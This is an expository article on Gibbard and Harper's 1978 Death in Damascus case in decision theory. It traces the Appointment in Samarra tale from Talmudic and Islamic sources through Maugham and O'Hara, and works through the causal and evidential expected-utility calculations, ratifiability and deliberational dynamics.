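# Death in Damascus: Gibbard and Harper's 1978 Case and the Appointment in Samarra Story

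## The 1978 paper and its two kinds of expected utility

Death in Damascus is a decision problem about a man who learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. He will live only if he spends the day in the other city. Death's appointment book is based on reliable predictions of where the man will be, so deciding on either city gives him reason to think he would be safer in the other.

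The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the case in 1978, near the end of a paper called "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". The paper is one of the founding statements of causal decision theory (CDT), the view that a rational agent picks the act she can expect to bring about the best results. Its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. The two views usually agree. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a student more likely to pass, and news that she studied is also good news about her result. The views can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The man's choice of city is a sign of what Death wrote in the book weeks ago, but has no influence on it.

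### How the paper came about

The paper grew out of a puzzle in the logic of "if". It is tempting to think that the probability of "if A, then C" is simply the conditional probability of C given A. David Lewis proved that no "if" that forms a genuine proposition can have this property in general. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose some connective → did have the property, and kept it whenever the agent learned something new. By the ordinary rules of probability,

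prob(A → C) = prob(A → C | C) · prob(C) + prob(A → C | not-C) · prob(not-C).

Once the agent has learned C, her probability for C given A is 1, so the first conditional probability on the right is 1. Once she has learned not-C, her probability for C given A is 0, so the second is 0. The right-hand side therefore reduces to prob(C), so prob(C | A) = prob(C) whenever A rules out neither C nor not-C. In all such cases, A would be no evidence for or against C. But when a fair die is rolled, the probability of a six is 1/6, and it rises to 1/3 given that the number is even. The connective would require these two probabilities to be equal.

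Harper (2022) recalls in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* that Lewis presented the result at a 1972 meeting of the Canadian Philosophical Association in Montreal, where Robert Stalnaker responded. Stalnaker had by then found a use for probabilities of conditionals that differ from conditional probabilities. In a letter of 21 May 1972, later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, he suggested using them in deliberation. An agent deciding what to do compares what will happen if she acts with what would happen if she did something else, so she should weight each possible outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen". Conditional probabilities can mislead her, because an act may be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing the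 act. She would be acting to change her evidence while knowing that she leaves the facts as they were.

Gibbard first heard of the exchange from Harper at a dinner in Pittsburgh shortly before Christmas 1973. Their host, the philosopher Richmond Thomason, brought out a toy blackboard and told Harper to give a talk. The joint paper came out of a 1975 conference on decision theory at the University of Western Ontario, which Harper places in the spring and Gibbard in the summer. Harper had raised Lewis's result and Stalnaker's answer at a talk by Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the standard source for EDT, and Anatol Rapoport had offered to rearrange the schedule for a session on the subject. Gibbard was staying at Harper's house. Harper told him about it that evening, and after a long discussion they drafted a joint presentation.

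Harper says that Gibbard deserves far more of the credit for the paper, but Gibbard (2022), in *Reply to Commentators*, calls it very much the work of both. He says that its real news was what Lewis and Stalnaker had said to each other, which was still unpublished. He also regrets how the paper credited Stalnaker: "We buried our credit to Stalnaker too far in a footnote." On Gibbard's account, then, the theory's central idea is Stalnaker's. Gibbard came up with the Damascus example, though he and Harper had already discussed the point it illustrates.

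Northwestern University issued an early version of the paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1976), in January 1976 as No. 194 in a series of discussion papers. The 1978 text is on pages 125 to 162 of the first volume of *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory*. Gibbard's list of his publications (Gibbard, 2013) includes a 1981 reprint in the collection *Ifs*, where the paper directly follows Stalnaker's letter, and revised versions in anthologies from 1985 and 1988.

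One reader reports, in notes on the problem, that the freely available draft doesn't discuss Death in Damascus and that the case first appears in the 1978 volume. If so, Gibbard and Harper added it after January 1976. Their recollections neither confirm nor contradict this, and one reader's report is weak evidence, so 1978 is the safe date for the case.

### The two formulas

Both kinds of expected utility combine credences with desirabilities. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The desirability of an outcome o, written D(o), measures how much the agent wants that outcome, where the description of o covers everything she cares about. A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen", which Gibbard and Harper write a □→ c. On Stalnaker's account, it is true when c holds in the possible situation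 where the agent does a that is most like the actual situation.

Evidential expected utility, V, weights the desirability of each outcome by its probability given the act:

V(a) = Σ prob(o | a) · D(o)

Causal expected utility, U, weights it by the probability of the counterfactual:

U(a) = Σ prob(a □→ o) · D(o)

Both sums run over all possible outcomes. A follower of EDT picks the act with the highest V, and a follower of CDT picks the act with the highest U.

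In an example from Stalnaker's letter, the link between smoking and cancer lowers both the U and the V of smoking, but it lowers V more. A man is deciding whether to smoke, and he finds two explanations of the link equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker gives no figures, but suppose that 25% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, on either explanation. The probability that the man gets cancer is then 20 percentage points higher given that he smokes than given that he doesn't, and V reflects this whole difference. U reflects a difference of only 10 points, because he gives the causal explanation a probability of one half, and on the genetic explanation his risk is the same whether he smokes or not.

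The third section of the 1978 paper contains a result that shows exactly when U and V agree. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out the steps. Gibbard and Harper make two assumptions about counterfactuals. If a □→ o is true and the agent does a, then o happens; and for any act and outcome, either a □→ o or a □→ not-o is true. Together these imply that whenever the agent in fact does a, the counterfactual a □→ o is true if and only if o happens. Hence

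prob(a □→ o | a) = prob(o | a).

The weights in V are thus the probabilities of the counterfactuals *given the act*, while the weights in U are their probabilities before the agent supposes anything about what she will do. If the counterfactuals are probabilistically independent of the act, the weights are the same and U(a) = V(a). The formulas can differ only when doing a is evidence about whether a □→ o is true.

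Some critics of CDT want the agent to assess each act with the credences she would have after learning that she had done it. Fusco points out that, by the equation above, this amendment turns U back into V, so the critics do not get a third theory between the two.

The second assumption is the more doubtful one. Gallow gives an example in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*: a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, so each gets probability zero and the U of the bet is zero, the same as declining it. Lewis repaired the theory in 1981 by asking what the *chances* of the outcomes would be if the agent acted. Brian Skyrms avoided the problem in a related way, by averaging over the possible states of everything outside the agent's influence. Neither repair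 changes much for Death in Damascus, because the book already names a city, and that fixes what would happen to the man in each place.

The names "causal" and "evidential" did not come entirely from Gibbard and Harper. Gallow notes that the earliest versions of the theory scarcely mentioned causation, and that later writers made "causal decision theory" the standard label. Gibbard now thinks the label misleading, and would call U "instrumental expected utility" and V "auspiciousness". He gives the example of a person deciding whether to nod. If she were to nod, she would be indicating agreement, but the nod would not *cause* her to indicate agreement; in the circumstances, nodding is how she indicates it. Suppose someone has just praised an atrocity, and agreeing with such praise is bad in itself. That badness should count against nodding, and in U it does, because the counterfactual is true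 even though the nod does not cause the agreement. Brian Hedden has proposed the name "counterfactual decision theory" on similar grounds. Gallow thinks the change unnecessary, since the founders of CDT all worked with counterfactuals or accepted a formulation in terms of them. The older names have stuck, and the difference does not affect the Damascus case.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two formulas disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. She knows what the boxes may hold, and she knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that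 she would take that box alone.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice people make, and let desirability equal dollars. Then

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

Taking one box is much the better news. To calculate U, let q be her credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice cannot alter what the predictor has already done, so "if I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000" is true if the million is there and false if it is not, and its probability is q. The same reasoning applies to taking both:

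U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, and q drops out of the comparison.

This calculation agrees with a simpler argument from dominance, that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was. Such arguments work only if the states are independent of the act. In the 1978 paper's example, King David wants Bathsheba but fears that taking her would provoke a revolt. He would rather have her whether or not there is a revolt, but it does not follow that he should take her, because taking her may cause one. Gibbard and Harper showed that the choice between U and V depends on what "independent" means. Requiring that the act make no difference to the states leads to U, while requiring that it be no evidence about them leads to V. In Newcomb's problem, the choice makes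 no difference to the prediction but is strong evidence about it.

Not everyone accepts this verdict. The main argument for taking one box, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that people who take one box do better. On the figures above, they average $900,000, while those who take both average $101,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that anyone who took one box and found the million in it would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, though this doesn't change which choice is rational afterward.

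Whichever side is right about the money, taking both boxes has a property that matters a great deal for what follows. An agent who leans towards a choice gains evidence about the prediction, so q moves as she deliberates:

| What she expects to do | q | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Take one box | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |

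As she becomes sure that she will take both boxes, her expected payoff falls by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but taking both remains $1,000 better than taking one. Stalnaker noticed the same thing in his letter. He wrote that after making the rational choice, the agent should bet that she will fail to get the million, but she has no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since a different choice would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the box. Gibbard directly contrasts this with the Damascus case. Taking both boxes is better on the credences the agent starts with, on those she has when she expects to take both, and on those she would have if she expected to take one, so deciding to take both never undermines the reason for doing so.

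The man in Damascus has no option like that. The more firmly he expects to go to Aleppo, the more probable he thinks it is that the book lists Aleppo. Once that probability is high enough, the U of staying in Damascus exceeds the U of leaving. The reverse happens if he expects to stay. Philosophers call this decision instability, meaning that expecting to do one act makes another look better.

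## The tale of the man who flees to meet Death, and its sources

The dilemma in Damascus depends on what the man knows about Death's appointment book. Gibbard and Harper based it on a much older story, in which a man without that knowledge flees from Death and so arrives where Death is due to meet him. Storytellers have retold that story for about sixteen centuries. Their versions differ in who decides on the flight and how much that person knows, and these differences matter more for the decision problem than the names of the cities.

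### Solomon's two scribes

The best-known early version is in the Babylonian Talmud, on page 53a of the tractate Sukkah. While discussing a festival at the Temple in Jerusalem, the rabbis quote Hillel the Elder, who used to say that his feet took him to the place he loved. This leads them to a saying of Rabbi Yohanan, a third-century teacher in Galilee. As translated in the Fuchsberg Center's *Sukkah, Daf Nun Gimmel, Part 1*, he said that a man's feet "are his guarantors" and "lead him to the place where he is wanted". A guarantor is responsible for someone else's debt, so the saying means that a man's own feet will take him to his death when it is due.

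A story about Elihoreph and Ahyah, two scribes of King Solomon, illustrates the saying about a man's feet. One day Solomon notices that the Angel of Death looks distressed and asks him why. The angel answers that he has orders to take the two scribes. Solomon hands them over to demons and sends them to the district of Luz, where they die. The next day the angel is smiling, because Solomon has sent the men to the place where the angel had to collect them. Solomon then repeats the saying.

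The choice of Luz explains the angel's distress. In legend, nobody dies inside the city, and the angel takes the scribes at its gate. According to OU Torah's *Siman*, a summary of the page, he was sad because he had orders to take the two men and had not been able to. The angel is not surprised in this version, and Solomon solves his problem by sending the men to Luz.

The passage is from the Gemara, later rabbis' discussion of the Mishnah, the code of Jewish law from around 200 CE. Yohanan taught after the Mishnah was complete, and the Babylonian Gemara took roughly its present form around the sixth century. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, labels the passage correctly, but popular accounts sometimes date it too early. For example, a post on the blog Creature and Creator assigns it to the Mishnah.

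The Jerusalem Talmud, from about 400, has a plainer version. In the translation in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Kilayim*, Solomon sees the angel looking at the scribes and grinding his teeth. Solomon says a word and puts them "into space", and the angel fetches them from there and comes back laughing. The angel explains that God had told him to take the men from space, and that he had been wondering who would put them there until God gave Solomon the idea. This Talmud attributes the saying about feet to a different rabbi, Hama bar Hanina. A companion story ends without a joke. A rabbi sees the angel grinding his teeth at two students and sends them south, hoping that exile will atone for them, and the angel takes them there.

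Reuven Kiperwasser (2016), in *גורלם המר של אליחורף ואחיה* ("The Bitter Fate of Elihoreph and Ahiah"), argues that the story travelled from Palestine to Babylonia. The Babylonian narrator kept its core, attributed the saying to Solomon and used it to frame the story. He also added the deathless city, which Kiperwasser traces to the surrounding Iranian culture. On this reading, the Babylonian version has a philosophical point that the older one lacked, which is that a man's own acts lead him to his death, and fleeing death takes him straight to it.

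That is very nearly the moral of the modern tale, except that Solomon, not the scribes, makes the mistaken decision. He knows that Death wants the two men but doesn't know where.

### Solomon and the man carried to India

In the Islamic versions, the threatened man asks to leave. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, a ninth-century scholar, included one in his *Zuhd*, a collection on renouncing the world. In the machine translation on Hadith Unlocked, the Angel of Death visits Solomon and stares at one of his companions. When the man learns who the visitor was, he says the angel looked as if he meant to take him, and asks for the wind to carry him to India. Solomon calls the wind, which carries him there.

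Rumi's *Masnavi*, a thirteenth-century Persian poem, includes a story with the same plot. In Microfables' *Azrael and King Solomon* (2020), a very short retelling based on A. J. Arberry's prose translation, a courtier thinks that Azrael, the Angel of Death, looked at him angrily. Azrael later tells Solomon that he was only astonished to see the man there, because he knew the man would die in India that day. Death's surprise, which also appears in Gibbard and Harper's version, was therefore part of the tale at least seven centuries earlier. In Rumi's poem, a group of animals tells the story to a lion to argue that resisting fate is futile.

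The ninth-century date is secure. *The Mythological Background of the Story of Solomon and Azrael's Gaze*, a study by a professor of Persian literature, traces the oldest known Arabic text to a collection by Ibn Abi Shayba from the early third Islamic century (the early ninth century CE). The theologian al-Ghazali retold the story around 1099, and the poet Attar also told it before Rumi. The story may be older than the ninth century. Ahmad's text comes with a list of the people who passed the story on, ending with Shahr ibn Hawshab, who died in the early eighth century, but such a list is much weaker evidence than a surviving book.

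The same study makes the bolder claim that the story began in India and became attached to Solomon only after it had moved west into Arabic and Persian. Solomon cannot have entered the story that late, since he already appears in the Jerusalem Talmud's version, some four centuries before Ibn Abi Shayba. The Jewish versions could still derive from an Indian original, but showing that would require an Indian text from before about 400 CE. The study's bibliography includes modern Indian story collections from 2009 and 2022.

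A different tale, without Solomon, has much less reliable origins. Idries Shah, a popular writer on Sufism (the mystical tradition of Islam), published "When Death Came to Baghdad" in his *Tales of the Dervishes* in 1967. Charles Cameron reprints it in *The reversal of Maugham's Samarra*. A Sufi's disciple, sitting in an inn in Baghdad, overhears the Angel of Death tell a companion that he has several calls to make in the city over the next three weeks. The disciple decides he will be safe away from Baghdad, hires the fastest horse he can find and rides for Samarkand. Death then meets the disciple's teacher and asks where the young man is. The teacher replies that he should be somewhere in the city. This surprises Death, who has to collect the disciple in Samarkand in four weeks.

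This fugitive flees on his own initiative after overhearing that Death will be in Baghdad for three weeks. The information is true but doesn't include Death's plans for the fourth week.

Shah attributes the story to Fudail ibn Ayad, a highwayman turned Sufi who died in the early ninth century, and says he took this version from a work called *Hikayat-i-Naqshia*. He identifies no manuscript or edition, and there seems to be no independent support for the attribution. Fudail can't have invented the plot, because the Talmudic versions are centuries older. Shah's text can be safely dated only to 1967. The Creature and Creator post suggests that Maugham probably drew on the tale, but Maugham's play is 34 years older than Shah's book, and the post doesn't explain how else Maugham might have come across it.

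### The servant who rode to Samarra

The tale was available in English well before Maugham. In Longfellow's *King Solomon, before his palace gate*, a poem from *Tales of a Wayside Inn*, a guest begs Solomon for a wind to carry him to India. When the man is gone, the angel of death smiles and tells Solomon he has done well if this was Rajah Runjeet-Sing, since the angel was on his way to look for the Rajah in India.

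The version with a horse and two cities was circulating in Paris before the First World War, if Edith Wharton's memory is right. The American novelist recalls hearing it from the young poet Jean Cocteau in her autobiography *A Backward Glance* (1934), quoted in Black Gate's *Edith Wharton, Jean Cocteau, and an Ancient Mesopotamian Tale*. In the story, a youth who is a Sultan's favourite rushes into the Sultan's palace in Damascus and asks for his swiftest horse so that he can escape to Baghdad. He says that Death has just stretched out his arms at him in the garden, as if to threaten him. The Sultan lends him the horse and goes down to the garden to complain to Death. Death explains that he threw up his arms in surprise, because he has a "tryst" with the youth that night in Baghdad. Cocteau said that he had read the story somewhere, but Wharton never managed to trace it. The youth sets out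 from Damascus, as the man does in the 1978 paper, but there is no evidence of a connection.

W. Somerset Maugham gave the tale its most famous form in *Sheppey*, his last play, which opened at Wyndham's Theatre in London on 14 September 1933. Its hero is a hairdresser, nicknamed after the Isle of Sheppey, who wins £8,500 in the Irish Sweepstake and decides to spend it on the poor. His family has a doctor pronounce him mad. In the final scene, Death comes for him as a woman. When Sheppey says he wishes he had gone to the Isle of Sheppey, where she wouldn't have thought of looking for him, she answers with the tale.

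A merchant in Baghdad sends his servant to the market. The servant comes back trembling and says that a woman jostled him in the crowd. When he turned round, he saw that she was Death, and she made a threatening gesture. He borrows the merchant's horse and gallops to Samarra, about 125 kilometres to the north. The merchant then goes to the market and asks Death why she threatened his servant. She says it was only "a start of surprise". She was astonished to see the man in Baghdad because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra.

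Maugham's main innovation is to have Death tell the story in the first person. Kansas State University's *Study Guide to "The Appointment in Samarra"* points out that Death, as narrator, can't be omniscient, because something surprises her. She knows where she will meet the servant that night, but doesn't expect to see him in Baghdad that morning.

Maugham's setting can't be ancient, though people often describe the story as an ancient Mesopotamian tale. Baghdad dates from the eighth century and Samarra became an important city only in the ninth, but the plot is older than both cities.

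John O'Hara made the last line famous with his first novel, published in 1934, about a car dealer in a small Pennsylvania city who wrecks his business and his marriage over three days and then kills himself. Its working title was *The Infernal Grove*. Then the writer Dorothy Parker showed him the passage in *Sheppey*, and he took an epigraph and a new title from it, *Appointment in Samarra*. By O'Hara's account, Parker, his publisher and his editors all disliked the title. He kept it because it conveyed that his hero's death was inevitable.

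Later writers continued to adapt Maugham's version. In Donald Justice's poem "Incident in a Rose Garden", which Creature and Creator reprints, a gardener sees Death among the roses, quits his job and leaves, hoping to see California before he dies. The master goes out to confront Death, who explains that he did not threaten the gardener and only wanted the man to take him to the master.

### How the story reached the 1978 paper

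Gibbard and Harper's version is shorter than Maugham's and has only two characters. The online notes *Death in Damascus* reproduce it. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers "his ghastly composure" and tells the man he will come for him the next day. That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks on the door of the room where he is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there the day before because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo today.

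Gibbard and Harper say in a note that a version of the story from Maugham's *Sheppey* appears at the front of O'Hara's novel, and they add that the story is "undoubtedly much older". Older versions do appear in the Talmud and the early Arabic texts. A reader might reasonably conclude from the note that Gibbard and Harper took their example from O'Hara.

In his 2022 reply to Harper, on page 519 of the volume on his work, Gibbard, who came up with the example, writes that he heard the story from his mother as a child, with no idea where it came from, and read *Appointment in Samarra* only much later. He doesn't say whether he read the novel before or after 1978, but he already knew the story by then. O'Hara's epigraph, which the paper cites, is therefore a parallel and not Gibbard's source. His mother may still have got the story from Maugham or O'Hara, directly or at second hand. Gibbard doesn't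 say where she heard it or which cities were in her version, so the source of Damascus and Aleppo in the example remains unknown.

### What the fleeing man knows

| | Maugham, *Sheppey* (1933) | Gibbard and Harper (1978) |
|---|---|---|
| The journey | Baghdad to Samarra, on his master's horse | Damascus to Aleppo, on a camel he buys |
| What Death does at the first meeting | Makes a gesture, which the servant takes for a threat | Looks surprised, then says "I am coming for you tomorrow" |
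| Who hears Death's explanation | The merchant, after the servant has left | The man himself, when Death finds him |
| What the fleeing man believes | Death threatens him in Baghdad | Death will look for him in Damascus |

Maugham's servant doesn't know he has an appointment, whereas Death tells the man in Damascus that he has one and on what day. The man assumes the meeting will be in Damascus. He has no master to lend him a horse or question Death for him. Gibbard and Harper thus give the whole decision to the person whose life is at stake, who had no say in it in the Talmud.

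The tale leaves it unclear whether the man could have saved himself by staying at home. Rabbi Yohanan's saying suggests that he couldn't, since if a man's feet always take him where he is wanted, he would have ended up in Aleppo somehow. Gibbard and Harper can't leave this open, because there wouldn't be much of a decision problem if the man's choice made no difference to whether he lived. In their case, he survives if he and Death are in different cities.

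The man in the tale faces no puzzle. Suppose he is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus tomorrow, and it never occurs to him that Death's plans might reflect his own. He then gives himself a 90% chance of living if he goes to Aleppo and a 10% chance if he stays. He doesn't treat his choice as evidence of where Death will be, so U and V are equal for each act, and both favour leaving. His reasoning is sound, but he dies because he is wrong about where Death will be. If someone had told him that Death was due in Aleppo, he would have had an equally good reason to stay in Damascus, and he would have lived.

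After telling the story, Gibbard and Harper ask the reader to suppose that the man also knows about the appointment book and the predictions it is based on. Buying the camel then becomes evidence for him that the book lists Aleppo.

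## The decision problem, its payoffs, and why neither city can be settled on

Gibbard and Harper state the decision problem in a single paragraph, directly after the story. It is on pages 157–158 of the 1978 volume and pages 185–186 of the 1981 reprint, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes it in full. In paraphrase, the man knows that:

- Death works from an appointment book, which gives a time and a place.
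- A person dies if and only if the book is right about which city he will be in at that time.
- The book dates from weeks ago, and its entries come from highly reliable predictions.
- It contains an entry for him for tomorrow.

Because he knows all this, he would take being in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow as strong evidence that the entry names that city. The paragraph gives no payoffs, no figure for the accuracy of the predictions and no cost of travel. Later writers have filled these in, not always in the same way.

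### What each stipulation does

The book gives a place as well as a time, so Death will be in only one of the two cities tomorrow. If the book gave only a date, and Death came for people wherever they were, the man would have no reason to care where he spent the day.

The words "if and only if" mean that one of the two cities is safe, so the case is not an example of fatalism, the view that what is going to happen will happen whatever anyone does. Under fatalism, both cities would be deadly. Some retellings blur this point, such as *Death in Damascus* on LessWrong, in which Death tells us that whatever we decide will have been the wrong decision. In the 1978 case that is very probable but not certain, because a highly reliable prediction can still be wrong. Even a perfect predictor would not turn the case into fatalism, because the man would still have lived if he had gone to the other city.

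The entry is written too early for the man to influence it. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, makes the same assumption by saying that Death doesn't cheat. Suppose that Death did cheat, and filled in the book tomorrow morning after seeing where the man was. Going to Aleppo would then cause the entry to name Aleppo. "If I were to go to Aleppo, I would die" would be almost certainly true, as would the same statement about Damascus. For each city, U would equal V and both would be very low, and the man would have no reason to change his mind about either city.

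If there were no entry for him, he would be safe in both cities. Given that there is one, and that it names Damascus or Aleppo, exactly one of the two cities is deadly. His chances of survival in the two cities, as CDT measures them, must therefore add up to 100%, so anything that raises his chance in one city lowers it in the other by the same amount.

The stipulation about evidence separates the problem from the tale, but its wording is slightly too weak to ensure that the man can't settle on either city, because strong evidence for a hypothesis can still leave it improbable. The philosopher Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, supposes that the man starts out confident that Death will be in Aleppo, because Death was surprised to see him in Damascus. This clue might be so good that he gives the book a 60% chance of naming Aleppo if he stays and a 99% chance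 if he goes. Staying would still be strong evidence that the book names Damascus, since the probability of that would be 40% if he stays and only 1% if he goes. But he would have a better chance in Damascus whatever he expected to do, so he could simply stay there.

For the case to work, the man's evidence must be strong enough that, whichever city he supposes he is in, he thinks the book probably names it. Readers have always assumed this. Harper states the assumption openly in his 2022 chapter, where he says that if one sets the utilities and probabilities "appropriately", staying has the higher U whenever the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is above one half, and going has the higher U whenever it is below.

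### The payoff table and a worked example

For illustration, suppose life is worth 100 and death 0, and the predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever city people end up in.

| | The book names Damascus | The book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | Dies (0) | Lives (100) |
| Go to Aleppo | Lives (100) | Dies (0) |

Neither row is better in both columns, so the man can't use a dominance argument like the one for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He needs probabilities for the columns.

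V uses the probability of each entry given the act. If he goes to Aleppo, there is a 99% chance that the book names Aleppo, and the same holds for Damascus:

V(Aleppo) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

V(Damascus) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The two pieces of news are equally terrible, so EDT gives him no reason to prefer either city. His V for each city also stays the same as he deliberates, because it depends only on how accurate the predictions are.

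U uses his credence about the entry as things stand, and this depends on what he expects to do. Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The book can name Aleppo because he is going there and the prediction is right, or because he is staying and the prediction is wrong:

prob(the book names Aleppo) = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x.

The probability that it names Damascus is what remains, 0.99 − 0.98x. He would live in Aleppo if the book names Damascus, and in Damascus if it names Aleppo. Hence

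U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.99 − 0.98x) = 99 − 98x

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.01 + 0.98x) = 1 + 98x.

| Credence in going to Aleppo (x) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Higher U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.2 | 10.8 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 89.2 | Damascus |

By these figures, a man who is fairly sure whether he will stay or go should do the opposite of what he expects.

Harper puts death at −100 and a reprieve at 0, which lowers every figure above by 100 but doesn't change how they compare. The same pattern holds for any predictive accuracy above one half, provided that it is the same for both cities. At 60% accuracy, for example, U(Aleppo) is 60 − 20x and U(Damascus) is 40 + 20x. These lines are flatter, but they still cross at x = 0.5.

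### Why neither city is ratifiable

Philosophers now describe the trouble with a term that Richard Jeffrey introduced after the 1978 paper. Harper takes it from the second edition of Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, which came out in 1983. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility on the assumption that the agent has chosen that act. Jeffrey, whose theory was evidential, worked the idea out differently from Harper, who uses causal expected utility. Write U_a(b) for the U of act b, calculated with the credences the agent would have on the supposition that he has chosen a. Then, on Harper's definition,

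a is ratifiable if and only if U_a(a) ≥ U_a(b) for every alternative b.

The supposition changes what the man believes the book says, but not what would happen to him in each city given a particular entry. The test is therefore easy to apply to his two options.

If he has decided on Aleppo, he gives the book a 99% chance of naming Aleppo and a 1% chance of naming Damascus. Going to Aleppo then has a U of 100 × 0.01 = 1, and staying in Damascus has a U of 100 × 0.99 = 99, so going to Aleppo is not ratifiable.

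Now suppose he has decided on Damascus. He gives the book a 99% chance of naming Damascus, so staying has a U of 1 and going to Aleppo has a U of 99. Staying is therefore not ratifiable either, and since these are his only two options, he has no ratifiable option.

This proof leaves a small gap because it is about *deciding* on a city, while the original wording is about *being* in one, and people don't always do what they decide to do. Suppose the man carries out a decision with probability r, and that once he knows where he will be, his decision gives him no further information about the book. After he decides on Aleppo, his probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98r. This is above one half whenever r is, so the proof still holds if he is more likely than not to carry out his decision.

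The test doesn't help him choose, because both cities fail it equally badly. Weirich (1986) goes further in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, arguing from cases like this that an unratifiable option can still be the rational choice if the option that looks better, supposing one has chosen the first, is also unratifiable.

### What CDT recommends, and when

CDT always compares the two cities at a given credence, and they tie when x is 0.5. But once the agent settles on either city, CDT favors the other. Writers often say that CDT gives no answer in Death in Damascus, which can mean several things, some of them false.

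For any value of x, the formulas above give a U for each city, and one is higher unless x is exactly 0.5. At x = 0.1, for example, CDT favors Aleppo by 78.4 points. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reports a received view on which CDT, without a theory of deliberation, remains silent about the symmetric case. That is right only if CDT is supposed to name one city for every man in this position, whatever he currently believes. Armendt argues that it was never meant to do this. On his account, CDT endorses whatever has the highest U on the agent's *current* beliefs, and a new endorsement based on new evidence is an update, not a retraction. He compares it to an adviser whose advice changes as relevant information comes in, unlike one who wavers for no reason.

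That an act has the highest U now does not mean that it would keep the highest U once the agent had chosen it. The two can come apart even where a ratifiable act exists. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a problem in which a predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose act C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
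| C | 4 | 2 |

If the agent thinks the forecast was probably C, then A has the highest U. But choosing A would be evidence that the forecast was "not C", in which case B is better. B is the only ratifiable act. Armendt thinks that an agent who starts out believing the forecast was probably C should still choose A, since in his view a ratifiable choice is merely one that the agent would remain happy with. Others take ratifiability to be a requirement of rationality. Both sides can agree that in the Damascus case each city has the higher U at some credences and neither is ratifiable.

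The tie at x = 0.5 is a fact about the man's credences, and does not give him a third place to go. It is also easy to misread the figure of 50. It doesn't mean that he thinks he has an even chance of surviving. He still gives himself a 1% chance of living if he goes, and a 1% chance if he stays, so his overall chance of living is 1%. The difference comes from the counterfactuals. At x = 0.5 there are four possibilities:

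| Where he is tomorrow | City in the book | Probability | "If I were to go to Aleppo, I would live" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | Aleppo | 0.495 | False |
| Aleppo | Damascus | 0.005 | True |
| Damascus | Damascus | 0.495 | True |
| Damascus | Aleppo | 0.005 | False |

The counterfactual that he would live if he went to Aleppo has a probability of 0.5, but nearly all of this comes from the possibility that he stays in Damascus and dies there, when he would have lived in Aleppo. So 49.5 of the 50 points in U(Aleppo) come from a possibility in which he doesn't go. A defender of EDT will find this a strange way to value going to Aleppo. A defender of CDT will reply that the man is asking what would happen if he went, and that this depends on what is in the book, whether or not he actually goes.

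Whether the man swings back and forth between the cities, as people usually picture, depends on how abruptly he changes his mind. If he becomes certain that he will go to whichever city currently has the higher U, x jumps between 0 and 1 forever. If his credence instead moves smoothly towards whichever act looks better, x rises when it is below 0.5, because Aleppo looks better, and falls when it is above 0.5, because Damascus does. He then drifts to the tie at 0.5 without swinging.

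In an appendix to Harper's 2022 chapter, Brian Skyrms proves this for problems with two acts where confidence in either act makes the other look better and the acts tie at exactly one credence in between. He shows that the square of the distance from the tie always decreases, except at the tie itself. He also shows that a man who changes his credence in jumps will reach the tie if he shortens his jumps each time he notices that he has gone in a circle.

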